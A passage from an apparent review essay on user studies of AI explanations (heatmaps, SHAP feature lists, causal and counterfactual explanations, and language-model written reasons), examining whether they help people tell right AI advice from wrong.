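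In the second half of the experiment, participants had to predict what the AI would say about four new photographs. Good examples helped them predict its wrong answers about 34 percentage points more often than good highlights did. Yet in the first half, examples had made people more likely to accept wrong answers. As in the food experiments, how well people could predict the AI was a poor measure of how well they could judge it. The researchers ran these analyses without fixing their hypotheses in advance, so the details need confirming.

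In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) chose a task on which a heatmap ought to help. The task uses TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts identify the hotel rooms in photographs connected with human trafficking. A user submits a photograph, and the system returns the most similar ones from a large database. Many of these show a different hotel with similar furniture. The heatmap marks which regions of the two photographs led the system to match them, so the user can check those regions. If it marks the decorative scarves on two beds, for example, the user can see that their stripes differ and reject the match.

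In the study, 54 people from a university campus each tried to identify four hotels from photographs. Half could call up heatmaps. Nearly everyone found the right hotel on the two easy photographs. On the two hard ones, people with heatmaps scored 0.69 and people without them scored 0.63, on a scale where 1 means the right hotel came first in the person's list and 0 means it was missing. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Heatmaps didn't save time either, since people with them took about 180 seconds on a hard photograph and people without them took 162.

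The comparison is probably biased in the heatmaps' favor, because the researchers excluded seven people who had access to them and never used them. They couldn't exclude similar people from the other group, because they had no way to tell who would have ignored the heatmaps. That left 19 people with heatmaps and 26 without, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants who understood how image search works did better on the hard photographs and used the heatmaps about half as often as the rest. Several said they formed their own view first and then used the heatmap to confirm it.

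Wazzan and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with image heatmaps, which were no more encouraging. In one, heatmaps raised people's confidence without consistently helping them tell right predictions from wrong ones. In another, heatmaps made people worse at telling similar categories apart.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested heatmaps on clinicians rather than on students looking at birds and hotel rooms. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, first without AI and then with it. Half of them also saw heatmaps on the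 X-rays.

For some patients, the researchers used a deliberately biased AI, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. In those cases, the heatmap tended to mark parts of the image that were irrelevant to the disease, so it should have revealed the bias.

| | Change from the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI, advice only | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary AI with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
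| Biased AI, advice only | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. The clinicians were looking at the kind of image they see at work, and the heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of it. A highlight has its best chance of exposing an error under these conditions, as with the parked car in the flood example, but most of the harm remained. The clinicians were answering a survey. They might have looked more carefully with a real patient, but they would also have had less time.

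### A field experiment in job centres

Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, studied real decisions by counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. When someone registers as unemployed there, a counsellor must assess the risk that the person will still be out of work a year later. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors in six job centres used a model that graded this risk as low, medium or high. The model was trained on past records and used 95 features, such as age, education and previous spells of unemployment. Counsellors could keep the grade or change it.

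The 79 counsellors in three of the centres also saw a list of the six features with the highest SHAP values. For a high-risk grade, these were the six that had raised the risk most. The 77 counsellors in the other three centres saw only the grade and a risk score. In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had stayed unemployed.

The researchers wanted to know what happens when the list contradicts a counsellor's beliefs. They worked out those beliefs from the centres without SHAP, by looking at which kinds of people prompted counsellors to change the model's grade. College education stood out because counsellors there tended to lower the risk for people who had it, while the model tended to give them a higher risk. Both views can be partly true, since graduates in general may find work quickly, while a graduate who loses a job at 57 may be unusually hard to place.

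The main analysis covers 5,728 people whom the model graded as high risk. When the six listed features did not include college education, the disputed feature, final grades were right about 3.5 percentage points less often in the SHAP centres than in the other centres. When the list did include it, the gap was 10.4 points larger, at about 14 points. For the centres without SHAP, the researchers used the list that the counsellors would have seen.

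Most of the extra loss of accuracy came when counsellors overruled the model. In both groups, the grades they changed were less accurate than the ones they kept. For people whose list included college education, the difference was about 16 points in the centres without SHAP and about 28 in the centres with it. The list seems to have led counsellors to overrule the model about the wrong people.

The researchers assigned whole job centres, not individual counsellors, to see SHAP, and there were only six centres, so the gap might reflect some other difference between them. A difference in local job markets wouldn't easily explain it, though. If graduates near the SHAP centres had found work more easily, counsellors there would have been right more often when they lowered a grade, but they were right less often. The counsellors in those three centres might still have been worse judges of graduates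 to begin with.

The experiment also has only one disputed feature, college education, so we can't tell from the results whether any conflict between a highlight and a belief does harm or only conflict over this feature. Wan and colleagues accept that conflict could improve decisions where the counsellors know something the model doesn't. In this case the counsellors apparently didn't, and they got no feedback from which they could have learned it.

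### Do people read highlights as causes?

Wan and colleagues' explanation is that people mistake a highlight for a causal claim about the world. They make this argument in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment. Suppose the screen lists "aged over 56" as a reason for a high-risk grade. Strictly, this means that the person's age raised the risk the model assigned. But the list has the form "because of this, therefore that", and a counsellor will easily take it to mean that being over 56 keeps people out of work.

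She then compares that claim with her own view of what keeps people out of work. If the two agree, the list seems to confirm her view, and she becomes more confident. If they disagree, she focuses on the disputed feature, giving it too much weight and neglecting the rest of the file. Wan and colleagues call this *causal overattribution*. In the flood example, an analyst who sees the garden pond highlighted, and knows that ponds don't damage houses, might reject a grade based mainly on a collapsed wall.

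The 2022 paper tested the first half of this account. The researchers identified seven features that weighed heavily in counsellors' decisions. Showing counsellors the SHAP list raised their confidence by 0.28 points more, on a five-point scale, when the list included at least four of these features than when it included none. The difference shrank to 0.03 points when the comparison group also included cases with one or two of the features. This confidence has little to do with whether the grade is right, and it can distort later decisions. A counsellor with one training place and two equally high-risk candidates may give the place to the candidate whose list of features made more sense to her.

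The experiment gives fair evidence that people judge advice by whether the highlighted features fit their beliefs, as does the study by Chacha Chen and colleagues that used invented income profiles. It supports the rest of this account less well, because those beliefs needn't be causal and nobody asked the counsellors what they took the list to mean. A counsellor who has noticed that graduates usually find work within a few months, but has no theory of why, would still object to a list that counts a degree against someone.

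The best evidence that people misread explanations as causal claims is Tešić and Hahn's experiment, in which explanations of an AI's salary prediction led people to recommend office plants as a way to increase pay. Those explanations were counterfactual statements, however, and a bar chart may be less likely to suggest causation. Wan and colleagues recommend explicitly telling people not to treat the listed features as causes in the world, and a warning of that kind worked for Tešić and Hahn. It might not have made the counsellors' grades more accurate, though, because they might still have objected to the college degree.

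### The average over many studies

Results vary considerably between studies, so several teams have pooled them. In the largest of these analyses, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference.

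An earlier meta-analysis, which Pafla and colleagues describe, more directly compared AI advice with and without explanations. Adding explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. Out of hundreds of papers, only nine studies met the analysis's requirements, such as measuring how people perform without AI.

Both analyses pool different kinds of explanation, so they can't isolate the effect of highlights. They also measure overall accuracy, which can stay the same even when people accept more of both the right and the wrong advice. In a reanalysis of four earlier studies, cited by Casolin and colleagues, people were more likely to give up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one when the AI gave an explanation. The evidence was mixed on whether explanations also helped people adopt the AI's right answers.

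### Were the tests fair to highlighting?

The two most worrying results came from clinicians and employment counsellors. The common objection that participants were mostly lay people with little at stake, who can't be expected to spot what a professional would, therefore doesn't apply to them, though it is reasonable for the studies that used bird photographs and income profiles. Expertise may both help and hinder, because it gives a person more knowledge to check a highlight against but also stronger opinions that the highlight might contradict.

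Another reply is that the AI was weak. BERT is far less capable than current language models, and the employment model was an ordinary statistical classifier. A better AI would give better advice, but the experiments tested whether highlights help people separate right advice from wrong, and it isn't obvious why highlights should do that better when the AI makes fewer mistakes. The remaining errors might be harder to spot, and, as the last section showed, a warning sign has to be more reliable to justify rejecting the advice of a more accurate AI.

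Highlighting methods could also improve, since the faithfulness of several in use is doubtful. But if poor methods were the main obstacle, we would expect human-made highlights to work better than machine-made ones, at least in a reading task where anyone can see which sentence matters. In the experiment by Pafla and colleagues, participants preferred the human-made highlights but judged the answers no more accurately with them.

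The most serious objection to these experiments is that participants had to predict outcomes nobody could yet check, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or a graduate would find work, so no highlight could have settled those cases. If explanations help only when they make checking easy, as Fok and Weld argue, highlights were bound not to help here. The results still matter because they show that highlights don't help with forecasts of this kind, which banks, courts and employment services use AI to make.

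In some of the other tasks, people could check the answer on the spot. The right title for Genghis Khan was in the passage, and the right bird was among the reference pictures. Highlights made no reliable difference in these tasks either. But reading a 150-word passage takes less than a minute, so a highlight saves almost no work. In that respect, these tasks resemble the small mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues.

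The hotel photographs were closer to a fair test, because people took nearly three minutes on a hard photograph. But a heatmap only suggests where to look. The user still has to decide whether two lamps are the same model, and the lamps they need to compare may be outside the marked region.

Highlights have also helped people with one kind of text task, sorting texts into two classes. In an experiment by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, which Casolin and colleagues compare with their own, people who saw highlighted features switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right and they had been wrong. They were no worse than others at resisting its wrong answers, but the improvement came entirely from accepting good advice. In an earlier study by Lai and Tan, which Alufaisan and colleagues cite, people did better at judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake when they had advice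 and an explanation than when they had advice alone. Most people don't know which words suggest that a review is fake, so highlights may teach them something about the task.

None of these experiments gave people material too long to read. Highlighting one sentence in a 300-page contract could save a reader hours, and if that sentence answers the question, she can check the advice in seconds. She would still need some way of knowing that no other page contradicts the sentence.

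## What have user studies found about causal explanations?

The most direct evidence that causal explanations help people reject wrong advice comes from one small experiment. In it, people who read causal arguments were misled less than people who read other explanations, but much of the difference may be due to the choice of images. Other user studies have mostly measured how well people can predict an AI, or have found that the kind of explanation did not affect whether people took its advice.

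The small experiment used almost the same task as the flood example. Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*, asked people to grade building damage from satellite images taken before and after a disaster. The researchers collected explanations from one group of people and showed them to a second group as an AI's output, but there was no real AI. The experiment therefore tests what causal explanations might achieve if an AI explained its advice the way people do.

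### How people explain building damage

Sixty people recruited online practised grading damage in 27 pairs of images, with feedback. They then graded ten more pairs, which showed the effects of hurricanes, floods, wildfires and an earthquake. The possible grades were no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed. Participants could draw on the images, attach a note to each mark and write an overall explanation. The researchers told them to convince other participants that their grade was correct.

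Two researchers sorted the explanations into six strategies, four of which were common enough to test:

- *Causal argument*: the explanation connects the damage with a disaster. Some people argued from signs of flooding to probable damage, others from a damaged roof to a probable hurricane, and a few gave a chain of several steps.
- *Comparison*: the explanation points out differences between the two images. This was the most common strategy.
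- *Extent of damage*: the explanation says how much of the building the disaster damaged, or whether it looks repairable.
- *Surroundings*: the explanation describes how many other buildings, or how much of the area, the disaster affected.

One of the remaining two highlighted the damaged part of a building, and the other gave reasons to be unsure. The second study left both out because they were too rare for the researchers to find good examples for every image.

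"Causal argument" is a broad category here. It includes "Flood water stood against the walls for a day and soaked them," which an analyst can check, and "The roof is damaged, so a hurricane probably hit it," which names a cause but gives her no reason to choose one grade over another.

### Five looks at the same building

Sixty new participants then graded four pairs of images each, with help from the supposed AI. The AI's grade was wrong for one pair and right for the other three. In those three, the marks on the image covered the damaged building fully, partly and not at all, respectively. Each participant saw each of the four strategies once, so 15 people saw each combination of strategy and scenario.

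Participants looked at every pair five times. Each time they chose a grade and placed a pin where they thought the damage was:

1. They saw only the two images.
2. The AI's grade appeared.
3. Marks appeared on the images.
4. A short note appeared beside each mark.
5. An overall explanation appeared.

The AI's grade alone swayed some participants. One had correctly chosen "minor damage" but, after seeing that the AI had chosen "destroyed", looked harder for a destroyed building and switched to the AI's answer. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, Morrison and colleagues measured how participants' answers changed between the second and fifth stages.

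When the AI's grade was wrong, accuracy rose over those stages for people who saw a causal argument and fell for people who saw any other kind of explanation. The table gives the p-values for these differences. A p-value of 0.008 means a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than one experiment in a hundred if the strategies had the same effect.

| Causal argument compared with | Change in accuracy | Change in agreement with the wrong grade |
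|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.008 | 0.041 |
| Extent of damage | 0.035 | 0.140 |
| Surroundings | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The two columns differ because there were four grades, so a person could abandon the AI's wrong grade and choose another wrong one.

Most of the improvement came at the fourth stage, when the notes appeared. One participant started with the right grade, switched to the AI's wrong one, and switched back after reading the notes, because their poor reasoning suggested that the original grade had been correct. The participant checked a claim and rejected the advice when the claim failed, which is how Fok and Weld say an explanation should work.

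When the AI's grade was right, the strategy made no reliable difference to accuracy after the second stage, so there is no sign that causal arguments also made people suspicious of good advice. The observed results resemble explanation B in the first section, which helped the analyst reject wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. But each combination had 15 people, so one person's answer changes its accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in underreliance.

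### One burnt building

The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one pair of images for each combination of strategy and scenario. The causal argument for a wrong grade came with images of a building that a wildfire had burnt to the ground, one of the two easiest pairs in the first study. The "extent of damage" explanation for a wrong grade came with images of a flood, one of the two hardest pairs. People who read the causal argument may have recognized that the grade was wrong simply because the building was so obviously gone.

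The experiment therefore shows how 15 people reacted to apparently just one wrong causal argument. That argument may also have been unusually poor, because its writer had misjudged a building that most people graded correctly and may have been careless or confused. To learn about causal arguments in general, researchers would need to test many arguments, not just more participants, and include some written by people who had made an understandable mistake.

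Morrison and colleagues knew that the images differed in difficulty, so they compared changes in accuracy instead of final scores. That only partly solves the problem, as the invented figures below show. They give the number of people out of 15 who choose the right grade when the AI is wrong, and the explanations are equally useless in both rows.

| | Images only | AI's wrong grade added | Explanation added | Change since the grade appeared | Change since the start |
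|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images | 13 | 6 | 12 | +6 | −1 |
| Hard images | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Many people who had the right answer for the easy images give it up when they see the AI's wrong grade, but most return to it after a few more looks. Few people can do this with the hard images because few had the right answer to begin with. The explanation for the easy images therefore seems far better if we measure from the moment the AI's grade appeared, but the two explanations are almost the same if we measure from the start.

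The actual results partly fit this pattern. When the grade was wrong, the change in accuracy from the first stage to the fifth did not differ reliably between the strategies (p = 0.67). Over the same stages, causal arguments reduced agreement with the wrong grade only relative to explanations based on the surroundings (p = 0.023). The causal argument seems to have undone the harm that the wrong grade had just caused.

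Undoing that harm would still be valuable. An analyst usually sees the AI's grade together with the images, so the practical question is whether advice with an explanation is better than advice alone. The second stage is the right starting point for that comparison, but every strategy needs to be tested on the same images, which this experiment didn't do.

### Marks in the wrong place

Causal explanations did worse in the scenario where the AI's grade was right but its marks missed the damaged building. Between the second and fifth stages, they drew people's pins away from the damage more than comparisons or explanations based on the extent of damage did (p = 0.019 for both). The difference from explanations based on the surroundings was not statistically significant (p = 0.275). Morrison and colleagues conclude that causal explanations with wrong locations may lead people to rationalise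 incorrectly.

However, the sharp drop came at the third stage, when participants saw the marks but hadn't yet read any of the causal argument. The marks alone had led them to the wrong place, and their confidence rose as well.

Morrison and colleagues suggest that people who argue causally tend to mark possible causes. Someone who thinks a flood damaged a house may circle the water instead of the house. This fit the instructions in the first study, where participants were asked for evidence, not the location of the damage. But in the second study, participants had to pin the damage itself, so a circle around the water would have misled them even if it correctly showed the cause. This account is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

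The images differed here too. The comparison explanation with the wrong marks accompanied images of an earthquake in which nobody in the first study had located the damaged building. Misleading marks can hardly reduce people's accuracy if they already can't find the building. Over all five stages, the strategies did not differ reliably in how accurately people placed their pins (p = 0.50).

The result is therefore a reason for caution about highlights at least as much as about causal explanations. It also shows a risk in combining the two. If an interface highlights the water and the text says the water damaged the house, the reader needs to know whether the highlight shows the cause or the damage.

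### Marks alone and marks with causal text

No group in the experiment was shown highlighting as a separate strategy, so the comparison between causal explanations and highlights depends on the change from the third stage to the fourth. Participants had the AI's grade and the highlights at the third stage, and were also given the notes at the fourth. In the group that saw a causal argument for a wrong grade, accuracy rose steeply once participants had the notes. The notes seem to have helped them notice an error that they had missed with the highlights alone.

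This is only weak evidence that causal explanations are better than heatmaps. People had drawn the marks by hand to support an argument, so the marks were not heatmaps. The participants were also looking at the same images for the fourth time, and some might have corrected themselves without any notes. Participants who saw other strategies also had a fourth look and didn't recover in the same way, but they were looking at different images. Morrison and colleagues report tests of the changes from the first and second stages to the last, but none for this step on its own.

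The comparison strategy had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance, probably because it told participants to do what they were already doing. They had both images side by side from the start, and their training had taught them to look for changes. Comparing the images is still useful, since it is how the analyst in the flood example would discover that the water beside a house is an old pond.

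Morrison and colleagues call their findings initial insights and recommend a larger study that tests all four strategies on the same images. Nobody seems to have published one. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare causal explanations of the case with SHAP scores or heatmaps and measure whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

### "Because he drank 4 units"

Psychologists have run more careful experiments on causal explanations, but these measured something else. In *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), 127 people learned about a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula based on the person's weight, sex, number of drinks, drinking time and whether their stomach was full.

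Participants first predicted the app's answer for 40 people and learned after each one what the app had decided. The feedback came in one of three forms:

- The causal group saw sentences such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units".
- The counterfactual group learned, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
- The control group learned only that John was over the limit.

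Everyone then predicted the app's answer for 40 new people without feedback or explanations. The next table gives each group's accuracy over both rounds and its average ratings afterwards.

| | Predictions correct | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was reliably better than the control group at predicting the app. The causal group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. All the differences were small, since 2 percentage points are less than one case in 40. The ratings differed more. People were clearly less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactual ones and trusted them less. They also rated causal explanations slightly below plain descriptions, though chance could explain that gap.

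The causal sentences may have done poorly because they contained so little information. "Because he drank 4 units" just adds the word "because" to a highlighted feature that the participant can already see in the table. It doesn't explain how alcohol builds up in the blood or why 4 units are too many for John. The counterfactual adds that the app would put the same man under the limit if he had drunk 3 units, so in effect the counterfactual group saw twice as many examples of the app's decisions. Warren and colleagues also note that the causal explanations gave no additional information. The experiment therefore shows little about explanations that describe a mechanism.

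The study also did not measure overreliance. The app's answer always counted as correct, and participants only had to learn how the app behaved and never had to decide whether to accept its advice. People's ability to predict an AI can differ from their ability to judge its advice, as it did in the experiments with plates of food and photographs of birds.

### What the reader already believes

Four later experiments, with 720 people in total, used the same app and dealt more directly with wrong advice. They also tested how much people's own knowledge matters. Some participants learned about the drink-driving app, and others about an app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. The two apps worked the same way, but the chemical version replaced familiar features with technical ones; for example, a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC10 or EC50.

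Each participant studied 16 decisions with either causal or counterfactual explanations, then saw 16 new cases without the app's decision. In two experiments, they predicted what the app would decide. In the other two, they imagined that the case was their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Two of the four experiments used an app that was always wrong. It reversed every decision and its reasoning, so an explanation might be that a man was under the limit because he had drunk on an empty stomach.

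| Answers that matched the app's | Drink-driving | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct app, predicting its decision | 66% | 56% |
| Correct app, making one's own decision | 63% | 57% |
| Wrong app, predicting its decision | 42% | 52% |
| Wrong app, making one's own decision | 43% | 53% |

When people knew the subject, they agreed more often with the correct app and less often with the wrong one, whose explanations they also rated as less helpful. Most adults know that drinking on an empty stomach strengthens alcohol's effects, so they can see that the reversed explanation is absurd. Hardly anyone can judge an explanation that a chemical is safe because of its PNEC rating. These results fit Chacha Chen and colleagues' argument that readers need some knowledge of the task.

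Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiments can't show how much the explanations contributed. The app's decisions were absurd enough on their own to put off anyone who knew about alcohol. Participants also made their choices on new cases without seeing any advice about them, so the experiments measured what people had learned from the app, not whether they would accept a particular recommendation. The app was also wrong every time, which no real product would be, and occasional errors would be much harder to catch.

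Prior knowledge can also hurt when it is wrong or doesn't apply to the case, as seems to have happened with the employment counsellors in the last section. A causal explanation that conflicts with the reader's beliefs could do even more harm than a list of features, because it explicitly states what causes what. The experiments with the drink-driving app don't address this danger, since people's beliefs about alcohol were mostly right.

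People's knowledge of the subject mattered much more than whether the explanation was causal ("because") or counterfactual ("if"). When the app was correct, counterfactuals slightly improved people's own decisions, but this depended on the outcome. People decided better after counterfactual explanations in cases where the person was safe, and after causal ones where the person was over the limit or the chemical was unsafe. This may be because a counterfactual about a safe case and a causal statement about an unsafe one both mention the bad outcome, which may have made people pay more attention. When the app was wrong, people decided equally well after either kind of explanation.

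### Explaining a game-playing agent

A more detailed causal explanation might help people more than a single "because" statement. Madumal and colleagues developed one for software agents that learn by trial and error, and tested it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019). Their agents played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight.

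The method uses a structural causal model with the agent's actions added, as defined in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A variable has a separate equation for each action, or set of actions, that can influence it. The number of soldiers, for example, might follow one equation when the agent trains troops and another when it attacks. The software learns the model while the agent learns to play.

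The software answers "Why did the agent do A?" by following the effects of the action through the model. It answers "Why not B?" by working out what would have happened after B and reporting the difference. A sentence template turns the result into text. For example, the explanation might be that the agent built barracks because barracks produce soldiers, which it needs to destroy the enemy's buildings.

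In the user study, 120 people watched the agents play and then received explanations of the agents' actions. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. According to a survey, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), people who saw the causal explanations were significantly better at predicting the agent's behaviour and more satisfied with the explanations than people in the comparison groups, but they did not trust the agent significantly more.

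This is better evidence than the drink-driving experiments that causal explanations can teach people how a system works. A chain of causes from an action to a goal seems to help people anticipate the next action. But the participants only watched the agent, which gave them no advice, and they had no decision to make. If an agent builds barracks because it wrongly predicts an attack, a faithful explanation helps a spectator predict that it will build more. These results don't show whether someone who had to approve the agent's plan would notice the mistake.

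### Counterfactuals against feature scores

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest test of reliance, which compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. The 286 participants answered common-sense questions about short stories, such as which season would suit a hiker who likes cool weather and dislikes insects, but whose allergies flare up when flowers bloom. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question. The researchers told participants that each suggestion came from a different assistant, so that they wouldn't form a view of any one assistant.

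The explanations included scores for the importance of each feature in the story, a sentence identifying the most important feature, and a counterfactual. The counterfactual consisted of the second most likely answer and the change to the story that would make it correct. For instance, if the assistant suggested autumn for the hiker, the counterfactual might be that the answer would have been spring if she had no allergies. Other groups saw a small decision tree, similar cases, or two versions of the assistant's confidence. The researchers wrote all the explanations.

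In the main part of the study, 5 of the 14 suggestions were wrong. Whether people saw counterfactuals, feature scores or no explanation made no significant difference to how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took, or how often they accepted right or wrong suggestions.

People did rate the explanations differently on a questionnaire about how understandable and useful they were. Counterfactuals had the highest average rating and were the only kind that people rated significantly above no explanation. Feature scores came fourth among the seven kinds, but their ratings didn't differ reliably from those of counterfactuals. As in the food experiments, the ratings didn't predict people's decisions well.

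After each suggestion, participants rated how much they agreed with it, but these ratings didn't match their behaviour either. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw feature scores disagreed with it on average, while people who saw decision trees mildly agreed. Yet the groups accepted wrong suggestions about equally often. Silva and colleagues think people may accept an assistant's answer even when they disagree with it, perhaps because the assistant never sounds unsure. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from agreement ratings based on a single question.

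The study had only about 36 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The questions, like small mazes, were also easy to work through without help, so checking an explanation saved people little effort. The researchers also wrote explanations that supported the assistant's suggestion whether it was right or wrong. If the explanations of wrong answers were as sensible as those of right ones, nobody could have used them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

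Two earlier experiments on other tasks are no more favourable to causal explanations of the model. Wang and Yin's study of reoffending and forest types, described in the last section, also tested counterfactuals. According to Morrison and colleagues, these did not help people calibrate their trust. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Participants who saw rules contrasting the advice with an alternative said they understood the app better, but they could not predict it any better and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

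These results are unsurprising because software can usually find some change to the input that would reverse the AI's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The flooded house and the sound house with the pond, for instance, get the same counterfactual. A reader can catch an error from a counterfactual only if it names a feature that plainly shouldn't matter. The causal arguments in the building-damage experiment were claims about the building, which a reader could compare with the images. None of the experiments with counterfactuals gave people such a claim to check, so their poor results don't contradict Morrison and colleagues' finding.

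## Do written reasons help people tell good advice from bad?

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, even when nobody asks. In most experiments so far, these reasons have made people more willing to accept the AI's advice without making them better at catching its mistakes. Links to sources and reasons that visibly contradicted themselves have been more helpful for catching mistakes.

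Written reasons can contain a causal explanation, but they don't have to. To support the grade "major damage", a language model could write any of these:

- "There is brown water beside the house." (a description)
- "The fire service's log records a rescue at this address." (a citation)
- "The damage to this house is clearly severe." (an assertion)
- "Water stood against the walls for a day and soaked them, so they have probably lost strength." (an argument from a cause)

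Only the argument is a causal explanation of the case, and the analyst can test it against the image from before the flood. She can check the description at a glance, but it would also be true of the undamaged house with the pond. The citation is useful if she can open the log, and the assertion gives her nothing to check.

A typical paragraph from a language model mixes all of these. The experiments with written reasons didn't separate them, so they show how people respond to fluent text in favour of an answer, but not whether causal content would help.

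### Text against highlights

*AI Knows Best* (Eason Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with highlights on the same task. Its 95 participants (47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online) judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise is specific and credits the student's effort, so "good job" alone doesn't qualify. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist determined the correct answers.

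Each person judged 20 messages in each of five conditions: without AI, with a verdict from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), and with that verdict plus a written reason, highlights or both. GPT-4 was right about 16 of every 20 messages. The researchers made sure that its first five verdicts were right, so that early mistakes wouldn't put people off. This may have made people trust it more.

The table combines the two groups. The first row gives the results without AI, so "wrong advice accepted" there means that people made the same mistake as GPT-4 without seeing its verdict.

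| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 70% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict and highlights | 72% | 15% | 73% |
| Verdict and text | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict, highlights and text | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Text explanations increased overreliance by about 6 percentage points and reduced underreliance by about 3, both statistically significant changes. Highlights had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and people with AI were still less accurate than GPT-4 alone, which scored 80%.

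Out of every 100 decisions, written reasons led people to make about 2.5 more correct ones where GPT-4 was right and about 1.2 fewer where it was wrong. The net effect was positive only because GPT-4 was usually right. If people responded the same way to written reasons from a weaker AI, those reasons would lower their accuracy if the AI was right less than about two thirds of the time.

The comparison is less informative about highlighting in general. GPT-4 produced the highlights by copying out the tutor's message and marking the parts it classified as good praise. This makes them closer to written reasons than to SHAP scores or heatmaps, which software computes from the model's behaviour. The highlights also marked only the good parts, so they were probably little help when GPT-4 classified a message as ineffective. GPT-4 made four mistakes in every 20 messages, and in three of them it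 wrongly classified a message as ineffective.

The task was also so quick that an explanation could save people little work. They took about 7 seconds per message without AI and 6 with only the AI's verdict, but 10 to 13 seconds when there was an explanation to read. As with the small mazes in the experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, doing the task was about as easy as checking the AI's answer.

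The trained tutors were no more accurate than the other participants without AI (70% against 71%), but they were more sceptical of GPT-4. When they saw only its verdict, they accepted 66% of its wrong answers and rejected 21% of its right ones, compared with 76% and 13% for the others. When they also saw a written reason, they accepted 75% of the wrong answers, and the two groups no longer differed significantly. The written reasons seem to have removed much of the tutors' scepticism, which had helped them reject wrong answers.

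### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used factual questions with definite answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Participants looked for sources to confirm what they read and became suspicious when a response contradicted itself.

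The researchers then tested these features in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight questions, each after seeing a response from "Theta", a fictional language model that was right half the time. Some responses gave only the answer, while others added a paragraph of reasons, links to three sources, or both. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, wrote the reasons, and the links came from the search engine Perplexity AI. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

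The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others. They show the share of decisions people would get right with an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and with one that is right 80% of the time, assuming the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers don't change.

| | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Correct decisions (AI right 50%) | Correct decisions (AI right 80%) |
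|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Answer and reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Answer, reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The study used questions chosen because most people get them wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people already believed. Adding reasons made people accept more answers of both kinds. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what an explanation should do.

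The best design still depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone worked best when the AI was right half the time. On these figures, adding the reasons would help once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, because people then lose more by rejecting right answers. That gain is of the same kind as in the tutoring experiment.

People rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Among responses with reasons and no sources, the average was 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so the ratings gave no indication of whether the answer was right. This is less surprising given that the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, asking it why that answer was correct, and it produced a good case for either side. They note that these responses resembled what ChatGPT wrote when they asked only the question.

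Having experts write the reasons does not always prevent this problem. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, expert-written reasons also led people to accept more wrong answers.

#### Did people open the sources?

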